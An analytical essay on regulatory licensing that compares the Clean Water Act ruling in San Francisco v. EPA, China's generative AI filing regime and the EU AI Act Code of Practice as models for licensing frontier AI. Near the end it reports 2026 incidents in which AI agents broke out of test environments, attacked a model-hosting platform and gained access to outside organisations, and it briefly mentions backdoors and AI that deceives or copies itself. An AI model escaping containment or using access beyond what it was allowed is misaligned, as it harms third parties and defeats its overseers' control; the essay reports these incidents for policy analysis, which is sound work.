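Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, nobody may discharge pollutants from a pipe, ditch or similar source into the waters the Act covers without a permit, which is a form of licence. The EPA issues some permits, and authorised state agencies issue the rest.

Most permits start from what treatment technology can achieve. For many industries, the EPA publishes effluent limits that cap the quantity or concentration of each pollutant in a plant's waste. The plant can usually meet a limit by any method it likes.

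Where the EPA has published no limit, the permit writer sets one for the individual plant using "best professional judgment". EPA regulations require the writer to consider which technology suits that class of plant, anything unusual about the applicant, and factors such as cost and the age of the equipment. Suppose a factory makes a new battery chemical, and each litre of its untreated wastewater contains 40 milligrams of a toxic metal. If similar factories use a filter that removes 95 per cent of the metal, the writer might set a limit of 40 × 0.05 = 2 milligrams per litre.

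Best professional judgment thus lets an agency lawfully turn unwritten practice into a case-specific condition. No law obliged the other factories to fit the filter, but the new factory must now match the filter's performance. The judgment can be hard to reverse. If the EPA later publishes a looser limit, the Act generally forbids the agency to relax the permit's limit at renewal for that reason alone. This stops permits from weakening over time, but an AI regulator with less experience than the EPA might want more freedom to correct its mistakes.

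A permit writer's discretion is also limited to conditions closely related to the discharge. The D.C. Circuit (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected most of the challenges to the EPA's permit regulations but sided with the challengers over permit conditions unrelated to effluent limits.

Technology-based limits may leave the water too dirty, for example if many plants discharge into a small river. States therefore set water quality standards based on uses such as swimming or fishing. Section 1311(b)(1)(C) of the Act requires permits to include "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet those standards, whatever it costs the discharger.

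In return, a discharger that follows its permit counts as complying with the Act, under a provision known as the permit shield. The Sixth Circuit applied the shield to a Kentucky coal mine that had discharged selenium, although the mine's permit limited several other pollutants and did not mention selenium. But a discharger loses the shield if it breaks any permit condition. The MGKF Litigation Blog (2017), written by a law firm, describes how another coal company, Fola, lost in the Fourth Circuit for this reason. Fola's permit incorporated a rule against violating water quality standards, so the company could breach the permit through a pollutant that had no numerical limit.

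### What San Francisco could not work out

San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and rainwater from 250 miles of sewers serving about 250,000 people. Because both run through the same pipes, heavy rain can overwhelm the plant and send untreated sewage into the Pacific. Building separate pipes would be enormously expensive. An EPA policy that Congress later made binding instead requires cities with combined sewers to adopt nine minimum controls, then write and carry out a long-term plan.

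In 2019 the EPA added two conditions when it renewed the plant's permit. The first required that the city not "cause or contribute to a violation of any applicable water quality standard". The second required that neither the treatment nor the discharge "create pollution, contamination, or nuisance", as California's water code defines those terms.

These are end-result conditions, because they require a certain outcome in the ocean and leave the city to work out how to achieve it. The city complained that it could follow every specific instruction in the permit and still break the law. It might not know it had done so, since collecting enough data to detect a fall in water quality can take months. The city also could not tell from the conditions whether to build a larger storage tank, treat the water differently or do something else.

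The statute allows a fine of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, even if the discharger was not careless. The EPA raises this figure for inflation. If the city broke one standard for 90 days before anyone noticed, it could owe 90 × $25,000 = $2.25 million at the statutory rate. In a separate suit over San Francisco's other combined plant, on the bay, the plaintiffs sought $10 billion in penalties. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office says that more than 60 outside parties joined the city in the Supreme Court, and that Boston, New York and Washington, D.C., shared its concerns.

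The Court decided the case on whether the EPA had authority to impose the conditions, not on whether they gave the city fair notice. According to the Federalist Society's *Textualism, the Clean Water Act, and San Francisco v. EPA*, the city had also argued that the conditions were arbitrary because they were so uncertain. The city lost that argument in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and dropped it before the Supreme Court.

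### How the majority read the statute

The city mainly argued that section 1311 allows only effluent limits, a reading that would have made many ordinary permit conditions unlawful too. Eight justices rejected this argument because Congress wrote "effluent limitation" in two neighbouring paragraphs but only "limitation" in the disputed one.

Justice Alito, writing for the majority, accepted a narrower argument. He read "limitation" to mean a restraint imposed from outside. If a permit requires only that the ocean stay clean, he reasoned, the restraint comes from the city's own plan. The Act also refers to limitations needed to "implement" or "meet" water quality standards, which he took to mean concrete measures. He compared the EPA to teachers who, when told to implement a mathematics standard, only tell their pupils that there will be a test and that they should pass it.

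He also relied on history. Before 1972, federal officials had to start from a polluted river and work backwards to find who was responsible, which achieved little. Congress replaced that system with direct controls on dischargers. In the majority's view, end-result conditions would restore the old system, without any rule for dividing the blame when hundreds of dischargers use the same water. They would also make the permit shield nearly worthless, since it protects only those who comply with every condition.

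The EPA said it had used such conditions because it lacked the information to write better ones. The majority answered that the agency could set a deadline for submitting the information and refuse a permit until the applicant did so.

### The dissent

Justice Barrett, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, thought the majority had misunderstood the ordinary meaning of "limitation", which in her view includes limits that leave the method open. For example, an airline limits the weight of a suitcase without telling passengers what to pack, and a doctor can tell a patient to lose 20 pounds without prescribing a diet.

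She has the better argument about the word itself. Even a conventional effluent limit states a result, since the factory discharging the toxic metal must get down to 2 milligrams but may choose its own filter. The majority is more persuasive about what the condition measures. A passenger can weigh a suitcase before leaving home, and a factory can sample its own waste, but a city can't tell what the ocean's water quality will be by inspecting its own pipes.

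Barrett accepted that some end-result conditions might be unfair, but she would have let courts strike those down one at a time as arbitrary. The Second Circuit did this with one condition in 2015. San Francisco had little reason to complain about other dischargers, because no other significant one used that part of the ocean. The majority doubted that individual challenges would be enough, since penalties could build up while a case was pending.

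Barrett's practical objection is harder to answer. According to the Ninth Circuit, San Francisco had not updated its long-term plan since 1991. If a city fails to supply information and the agency cannot use a broad condition, the agency may have to refuse the permit, but a city cannot shut down its sewers. An agency could more credibly threaten to refuse a licence to a company that wants to launch a new product. Barrett also expected delays for small businesses covered by general permits, which set common terms for a whole category of dischargers, but the majority noted that no such business had supported the EPA.

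Her forecast of delay is still difficult to check. The EPA's general permit for industrial stormwater expired on 28 February 2026 without a replacement. Facilities already covered kept their coverage, but new ones had no general permit to apply for, and EPA (2026) expected individual permits to take about as long to issue as the next general one. Earlier versions of this permit also expired before their successors were ready, so the gap is weak evidence about the ruling's effect.

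### Conditions that remain lawful

The majority left permit writers with a wide choice. They may still use numerical limits on what leaves the pipe, and also narrative conditions, which state requirements in words. A permit can require:

- testing, record-keeping and reporting
- specified practices to reduce pollution, such as "best-management practices"
- operational requirements and prohibitions
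- a treatment plan for that particular site, with a timetable for carrying it out.

All of these can be case-specific. The majority also quoted, without objection, the part of the sewer policy that calls for a reopener clause, which lets the agency revise a permit if the controls fail to protect the water. The city must then comply with the revised terms, but it isn't liable for having followed the old ones.

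The EPA must therefore turn a water quality standard into specific instructions for the discharger, even when the standard doesn't come with a usable number. Manchester, New Hampshire, discharges treated sewage containing PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The EPA's regional office declined to assess whether this breached the state's general prohibition on toxic substances, because the EPA had not approved the state's numerical limits. On 12 August 2026 the EPA's appeals board sent the permit back. *There Is "Reasonable Potential" to See PFAS in Your Next NPDES Permit* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the office could have assessed the discharge against the general prohibition. If that showed a need for a limit, the office could have calculated one from the state's proposed figures, set one case by case from EPA criteria, or in some circumstances limited a related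 substance as an indicator.

### What has happened since

On 28 April 2025 the Ninth Circuit vacated the two conditions and returned the permit to the EPA (*City & County of San Francisco v. USEPA*, 2025). A law firm's survey, National Law Review's *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026* (2026), reports that EPA permits in New Hampshire and Massachusetts no longer contain the standard prohibition on contributing to violations. Washington State removed a similar prohibition from its general permit for construction.

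The position in California is less clear. According to the survey, the state's regional water boards have stopped including such conditions. But *Decision in City and County of S.F. v. EPA* (Cowan, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the boards did not think the ruling applied to large cities' stormwater permits, which come under a different section of the Act, and that they also claimed authority under state law to keep the conditions. The boards may have changed their minds over the following year, or the survey may describe other types of permit. If a state relies on its own law, the Supreme Court's reading of the federal Act will not settle whether the condition is valid.

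The environmental group San Francisco Baykeeper sued the cities of Sunnyvale and Mountain View in 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026). After the Supreme Court's decision, the cities argued that the end-result conditions in their existing permits were void. Judge Edward Davila rejected this argument in May 2025, ruling that they could not "collaterally attack the validity of the permit limitations", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Cities Denied Reconsideration in Water Pollution Suit* (2025). This means the cities could not wait until somebody tried to enforce a condition to argue that it had never been valid.

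*Did CCSF Actually Change Anything?* (2026), by Allen Matkins, a law firm that defends industrial dischargers, explains that Davila had to follow a 1995 Ninth Circuit precedent letting citizens enforce all permit conditions. He found some "tension" between that precedent and the new ruling, but not a clear inconsistency. The firm asks whether this leaves the ruling with any real force, a fair question for a discharger facing penalties today. Still, the rule against late challenges is older than this dispute and exists elsewhere. The Environmental Law Reporter (1999) summarises a D.C. Circuit decision that also stopped a company from contesting its permit during enforcement.

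Allen Matkins therefore advises dischargers to object when their permits come up for renewal. A frontier developer might need to object just as early, because a court could later enforce a licence condition without considering whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

### Two conditions for an AI developer

Suppose a regulator is considering two conditions for a licence to release a model:

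- *Condition A.* The model must not contribute to catastrophic harm.
- *Condition B.* Before release, an outside team must test whether the model helps non-experts plan the production of a listed pathogen. The developer must run a classifier that blocks such requests, keep its logs for a year, and report any bypass within 72 hours.

A year after the model's release, a group causes an outbreak. Its members used the model to summarise published papers and two rival models to correct their plan. Under condition A, the developer may have broken its licence, depending on whether a summary of public papers counts as a contribution. The developer couldn't have settled that question beforehand, and it couldn't control the other two models, much as one discharger on a crowded river can't control the others.

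Under condition B, an inspector can check whether the developer ran the test and the classifier, and so can the developer before launch. But the regulator may have chosen the wrong test, as happened with the nail test on Boeing's battery. If the licensing law also contained a shield, a developer that passed a useless test could escape a penalty. The regulator would need something like a reopener clause, and enough staff to notice when a test is no longer informative.

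A numerical limit on the model's answers would fall between the two. The regulator might require that the model give usable instructions in response to no more than one in 10,000 test requests. This would also set a result and let the developer choose how to achieve it, but the result would be measured in the model's output rather than in its effects on the world. It resembles a limit on the waste leaving a pipe, which the majority accepted.

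The developer could also write its own plan and be bound by it, as under Britain's goal-setting conditions. The San Francisco ruling does not prevent this, but someone must check the plan. Gaba (2019), a law review article on general permits, treats it as a problem in itself when dischargers write their own limits without review or approval.

The ruling interprets the Clean Water Act and would not automatically apply to an AI law. The majority relied on particular words in the Act, on what Congress repealed in 1972 and on the permit shield, and an AI licensing law might have no equivalent of any of these. If Congress expressly allowed conditions about outcomes, the regulator would have authority to impose condition A, although a court could still find it arbitrary or unconstitutionally vague. If Congress instead copied the Act's wording and added a shield, developers would cite *San Francisco*.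 A legislature that wanted both a shield and conditions about outcomes would have to say which prevails when a developer has followed every instruction but its model still contributes to a disaster.

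## China's registration of generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China normally has to test it against 31 listed risks, reach published pass marks, and submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The pass marks give the company figures it can check beforehand, which San Francisco's permit did not give the city. The CAC calls this procedure filing (*bei'an*), not licensing. The word matters legally because Chinese law restricts who may create a licence.

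### Which services have to be filed

The CAC and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms (translation in AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The Measures do not define the phrase, but a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people is an obvious candidate. An April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

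Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and let its own staff use it without filing anything. A licence that covers only release would also leave training and internal use unregulated.

The CAC requires a national filing for most new services, but an application that simply calls an already filed model only has to register with the CAC's local office. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, adds that a provider needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs one independently. A travel agency that sends its customers' questions to Baidu's filed model would therefore register locally, but it would need a national filing if it adapted an open model on its own servers.

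### From application to listing

The registry is older than the Interim Measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces it to two earlier regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes. According to the Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, companies had to report what service they offered, where they used it and what type of algorithm it ran on. They also had to write and submit their own evaluation.

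For a generative AI service, the steps are roughly these:

1. The provider assesses the service itself or hires an outside assessor. If it does the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality sign the report.
2. It applies to the CAC office where it is based, such as the one in Shanghai.
3. The local office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval.
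4. The CAC publishes the service's name and filing number.

The description of the third step comes from Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a weak source because it is an aggregator's digest of a press report. But it is consistent with the CAC's own announcements, in which the agency tells providers to apply through local offices and describes filings as completed at the national level.

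The first registered services opened to the public in late August 2023. Asian Legal Business reports that they came from eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime.

By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had 1,245 services on file, and local offices had registered 955 applications. These figures come from its latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August.

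| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures count services, not models or companies. One model can support several services, and one company can file many.

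The registry has also begun to cover new kinds of product. In September 2026 the CAC listed three services that run on phones, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, as etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported. The latest batch also includes a service that imitates human interaction. Such services now have their own rules, which cover AI that simulates human personalities and emotions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This follows China's usual approach, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes as addressing each technology as it emerges, with separate measures for matters such as labelling and ethics, instead of writing one comprehensive AI instrument.

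### What the tests measure

Article 17 requires an assessment but sets no standard for passing it. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the detailed requirements in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard that builds on TC260-003, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and has the same main pass marks.

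| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of such content |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

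The provider writes the test questions. Its main bank should hold at least 2,000, including at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Two more banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should not, should hold 500 each. The provider should update the main bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month. It must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful.

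These numbers tell a developer exactly what it has to achieve, which is more than the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in June 2026. But an average can conceal a complete failure on one subject. Suppose a model refuses nothing to do with promoting terrorism and behaves perfectly otherwise, and the question banks are of the minimum size:

- Main bank: 50 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 per cent of the questions concern terrorism, so the model scores about 97.5 per cent and needs 90.
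- Refusal bank: 20 ÷ 500 = 4 per cent of the questions concern terrorism, so the model refuses about 96 per cent and needs 95.

The model would usually pass both tests. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a 10 per cent failure rate doesn't mean that a tenth of ordinary conversations go wrong. Still, a regulator worried about a catastrophic risk would want a separate pass mark for it and a much larger sample. By the rule of thumb for the 787's batteries, a model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 questions could still fail about three in every thousand.

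Both documents give providers some flexibility. Under TC260-003, a company that doesn't meet a requirement can explain in its report, with proof, how another measure achieves the same effect. The 2025 standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets the 90 per cent mark for answers in its main text but puts most of the other numbers in an appendix marked "for reference". The letters GB/T also mark it as a recommended standard. CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. A company that needs its filing soon will probably meet the numbers anyway, much as American reactor operators follow non-binding guidance.

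Companies also helped to write the tests. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped to draft both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. Involving companies can turn unwritten safety practice into a standard, although it may favour the practices that the largest firms already follow.

### Political content and frontier risks

The first eight of the 31 risks fall under the heading of socialist core values. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism or violence. The next nine are forms of discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

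The test questions that a model should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The developer has to train it to give acceptable answers, which involves far more control over speech than a rule about what to refuse.

None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or a model escaping its developer's control. Two of them, endangering people's health and "other content prohibited by laws", could apply to an answer explaining how to make a nerve agent. But the provider would check whether the model gave such an answer to a prepared question, not whether it could help a determined user over several weeks.

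TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this, so a provider could comply by saying that it had paid attention. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this passage.

Some of the standard's security requirements would suit a frontier developer's licence. Providers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor for attacks on the model, and keep the training system separate from the one that serves customers. They must also reassess the model after an important update. For models on phones, the standard requires software on the device that checks answers against a list of keywords and keeps a log, since the provider can't monitor a phone that is offline.

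### Whether filing is a licence

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2019), in its *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing*, defines a licence by what happens and not by its name. An authority receives an application, examines it and permits the applicant to carry on a specific activity. Articles 14 to 17 then restrict who may create a licence:

- A national law may do so. If no law has been made, the State Council, China's cabinet, may do so by administrative regulation or, when necessary, by a published decision.
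- If neither exists, a local legislature may create a licence. A provincial government may create a temporary one, which needs local legislation to continue beyond a year.
- Lower-ranking rules may fill in the details of an existing licence. They may not create an additional one or add conditions that conflict with higher law.
- No other official document may create a licence.

Seven ministries and agencies issued the Interim Measures, but national ministries are not on the list of bodies that may create a licence. The Measures cite the Cybersecurity Law and several other statutes as their basis, but cite no provision in them that created a licence for generative AI. If filing is really a licence, these bodies therefore appear to have lacked the power to create it.

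Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators have in practice treated registration more like licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts his view with that of Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only register their assessments with local offices and do not need a licence before launch. The two-track system may explain part of the disagreement, because a company that builds on a filed model does little more than notify a local office, while a company with its own model needs the central CAC to accept its application.

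The text of the Measures supports Zhang. Article 23 requires a provider to obtain a permit only where a law or administrative regulation demands one, so the drafters evidently did not consider filing a permit. The penalties also support Zhang's view. If no other law applies, officials first warn the provider or order it to correct the problem, and they suspend the service only if it refuses or the case is serious. The rules on recommendation algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, even allow a provider to file up to ten working days after its service starts.

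Chinese academic writing mostly treats filing as different in principle from licensing. Wang (王, 2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of filing across many industries, argues that a duty to file gives officials the information to supervise an activity without prohibiting it. Wang also lists "filing-style licensing" among the abuses that harm businesses. Liu (刘, 2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, acknowledges that lawyers dispute the nature of algorithm filing, but would treat it as a factual act, one that records something without deciding anybody's rights.

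For a company with a new model, Sheehan's description seems more accurate, because the early chatbots opened to the public only after the CAC had accepted their filings. Figures on how many applications the CAC refuses or leaves pending could weaken this conclusion, but its latest notice gives only the number that succeeded. An American court could avoid this question, because the Administrative Procedure Act counts a registration as a licence.

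Calling registration a filing rather than a licence also affects a company's rights. Article 5 of the Licensing Law forbids officials to base a licensing decision on unpublished provisions. The secret American review framework of 2026 would not meet this requirement. Other articles require authorities to display the licensing conditions and required documents, forbid them to ask for irrelevant technical information, and let an applicant seek administrative review or sue. An authority that calls its decision a filing can argue that none of these protections applies. On Liu's view, a refused provider would presumably find it harder still to get into court, because the refusal would not be a decision about its rights that it could challenge.

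The State Council could fairly easily remove the doubt about authority by issuing an administrative regulation that turns the filing into an acknowledged licence, because the Licensing Law allows licences for activities that directly affect national security or public safety. The CAC would then have to follow that law's procedures, which may be one reason the government has not done this.

### Demands beyond the published text

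People who work with the registry often describe it as stricter than its rules, but there is little public evidence of particular unpublished demands. The best evidence is Sheehan's account, which describes how regulators behave in general. It does not show, for example, that the Shanghai office demanded a specific test that isn't in any document.

AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* claims more specifically that no wholly foreign-owned company has ever obtained the filing. If officials were refusing such companies as a matter of policy, they would be applying a condition that is not in the Interim Measures, which only require foreign investors to follow the laws on foreign investment. But AppInChina sells help with filings and offers no data. Few foreign companies may have applied, and their applications may have been weak. The Asia Society also found algorithms from foreign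 companies in the CAC's earlier lists, although these could have belonged to joint ventures or to simpler services.

On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, telling developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao [解 and 赵], 2023), a law firm's analysis, quotes the store's notice, which relied on the deepfake rules and on permits from the industry ministry. The removal is frequently cited, but it came two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, so it is weaker evidence of how the Measures are enforced than it may seem. The notice does show how a private company can make an official requirement stricter, since an app store has little reason to risk its own position over a developer's reading of the law.

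Academic criticism indirectly supports the idea that applicants face unwritten expectations. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a study of generative AI filing, recommends that authorities tell applicants what to correct and adopt clearer standards for different types of filing, which suggests that applicants do not already know what officials want. Sheng, Liu and Yao (盛, 刘 and 姚, 2026), in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究*, complain that the duties of the police, the CAC and the industry ministry are vague and overlap. A company could therefore satisfy one authority and then be told something different by another. The three work at a research institute of the police ministry, so they are unlikely to be exaggerating the confusion to discredit the system.

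The official documents show two departures from the Measures. TC260-003 required any provider that built on another company's model to use a filed one, whereas Article 7 of the Measures requires only that the model come from a lawful source. If filing is a licence, the committee added a condition to it, which Article 16 of the Licensing Law would forbid if it conflicted with higher law. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the requirement, but the easier local procedure is still open only to applications that use a filed model.

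The other departure helps companies. Article 17 makes no exception for applications that call somebody else's model, so the local procedure is a concession that the CAC made in practice and described in its notices. Hundreds of small developers benefit from it, but they would have little protection if the CAC withdrew it, because no article of the Measures mentions it.

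## The EU Code of Practice and the safety practice of AI developers

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that release frontier models, and lets the European Commission investigate them, fine them and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. It does not require companies to get permission or reach a published pass mark before release. The duties are broad, and the Commission judges compliance partly by what good developers already do. A safety practice that one developer adopted voluntarily can therefore become part of the legal standard for its competitors.

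### Duties without a licence

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities are at or near the most advanced. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers must notify the Commission of such models. Article 55 also requires them to assess and reduce the models' risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that developers should test a model before first putting it on the market, by "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

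A developer that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for an answer, so the Commission has to find any problem itself. Its AI Office can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 (European Commission, *Article 92*), it can test the model, appoint independent experts and require access to source code. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the limit for the largest developers.

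The European Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93 of the AI Act. The Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. It may request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text requires no such evaluation before a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence, since EU institutions must act proportionately.

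Article 93 also contains the Act's closest equivalent to a case-specific licence condition. If a developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. The commitments Anthropic gave the US government in June 2026 were never made binding in this way. One weakness of the European procedure is that a developer that wants to end an investigation may offer more than the Commission could have ordered, and will then have little reason to challenge the decision in court.

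### What signing the Code changes

Companies needed to know what Article 55 meant in practice, so the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write a Code of Practice. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part in the drafting, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 white paper discussed licensing, as a vice-chair.

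A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety and security framework, a company-wide plan for finding and controlling the risks of its models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework must cover what triggers an evaluation, which risks the company considers, how it will reduce them and who is responsible. The company must decide whether the risks are acceptable before it continues with development or release. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers, mostly by what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two.

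The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations. It is guidance, much like the industry guide to portable pumps that the NRC endorsed after Fukushima, and a company may comply with the Act in another way. Signing mainly changes how officials assess compliance. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's guidelines, officials concentrate on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, while a company that has not signed must show that its own methods satisfy the Act. Signatories also had a year of leniency, until August 2026, during which the AI Office would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

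A signatory could in principle follow the Code and still break Article 55, because the Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for European technical standards. The Commission would, however, find it awkward to fine a company for doing what its own experts had recommended. Signing therefore gives a company much less legal protection than the American permit shield, which protects a discharger that has followed every term of its permit.

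### How practice becomes the standard

The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as a collection of state-of-the-art practices. This standard is closest to the German "state of technology". The Code's glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of research and technology, beyond established best practice, so a developer cannot meet the standard just by doing what its rivals do.

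Most developers will look at their rivals and at the Code. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published a template framework that companies may copy (METR, 2025). The template draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on a survey of policies that companies had already published. Those policies predate the Code, so a practice can pass from one company's policy into official guidance and from there into other companies' policies. CSET expects the Code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard, to influence norms outside Europe.

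This circulation can raise standards, as relevant good practice has done in British nuclear licensing. It could also lower them if the largest developers all dropped an expensive precaution and officials accepted the change as the norm. The glossary offers some protection because it refers to the forefront of research, which stays where it is when companies cut spending. But someone at the AI Office has to know the research well enough to point out that company practice has fallen behind it. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, which is a long interval for this technology.

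### The Commission's first investigations

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies, some from China, had received the safety questions (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

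The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when agents built on their models broke out of test environments. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early November, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

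In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

The Commission may lack authority over these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer learns whether the Act governed a test only after the test has gone wrong, which is similar to San Francisco's complaint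 about its permit.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Recital 114, under which developers should take measures throughout a model's life, gives this some support. But a recital cannot override an exemption in the Act's articles. The Commission would have a stronger case if any of the agents ran on a model already sold in Europe, since Article 55 would then have applied to that model.

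The requests also show how a voluntary text can come to work like a requirement. Virkkunen told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, whereas the recital also mentions internal testing. The Code sets a more definite expectation of external evaluation, but exempts a developer whose model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. Virkkunen also said that the AI Office had sent companies guidelines on how to carry out an external evaluation, along with its questions. A company that has not signed the Code could fairly reply that it prefers another method, but it may not want to say so to an authority that is deciding whether to investigate it.

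### What developers have published

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

| Element | Policies containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
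| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The last row is important because a developer that tests a model with clumsy prompts may miss a dangerous capability, much as Boeing's nail test failed to reveal the danger in its batteries. Only seven of the twelve policies address this problem. A regulator might hesitate to require full-capability tests under a standard of general acceptance, but it could require them under a state-of-the-art standard.

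Policies that share an element can still differ a good deal. Several developers set a threshold for how much a model can help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI measures that help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Microsoft puts a model in its lowest category if it only repeats information that is already public, so its baseline moves as more is published. A licence condition that only required developers to "use capability thresholds" would therefore leave most of the details undecided, including the baseline.

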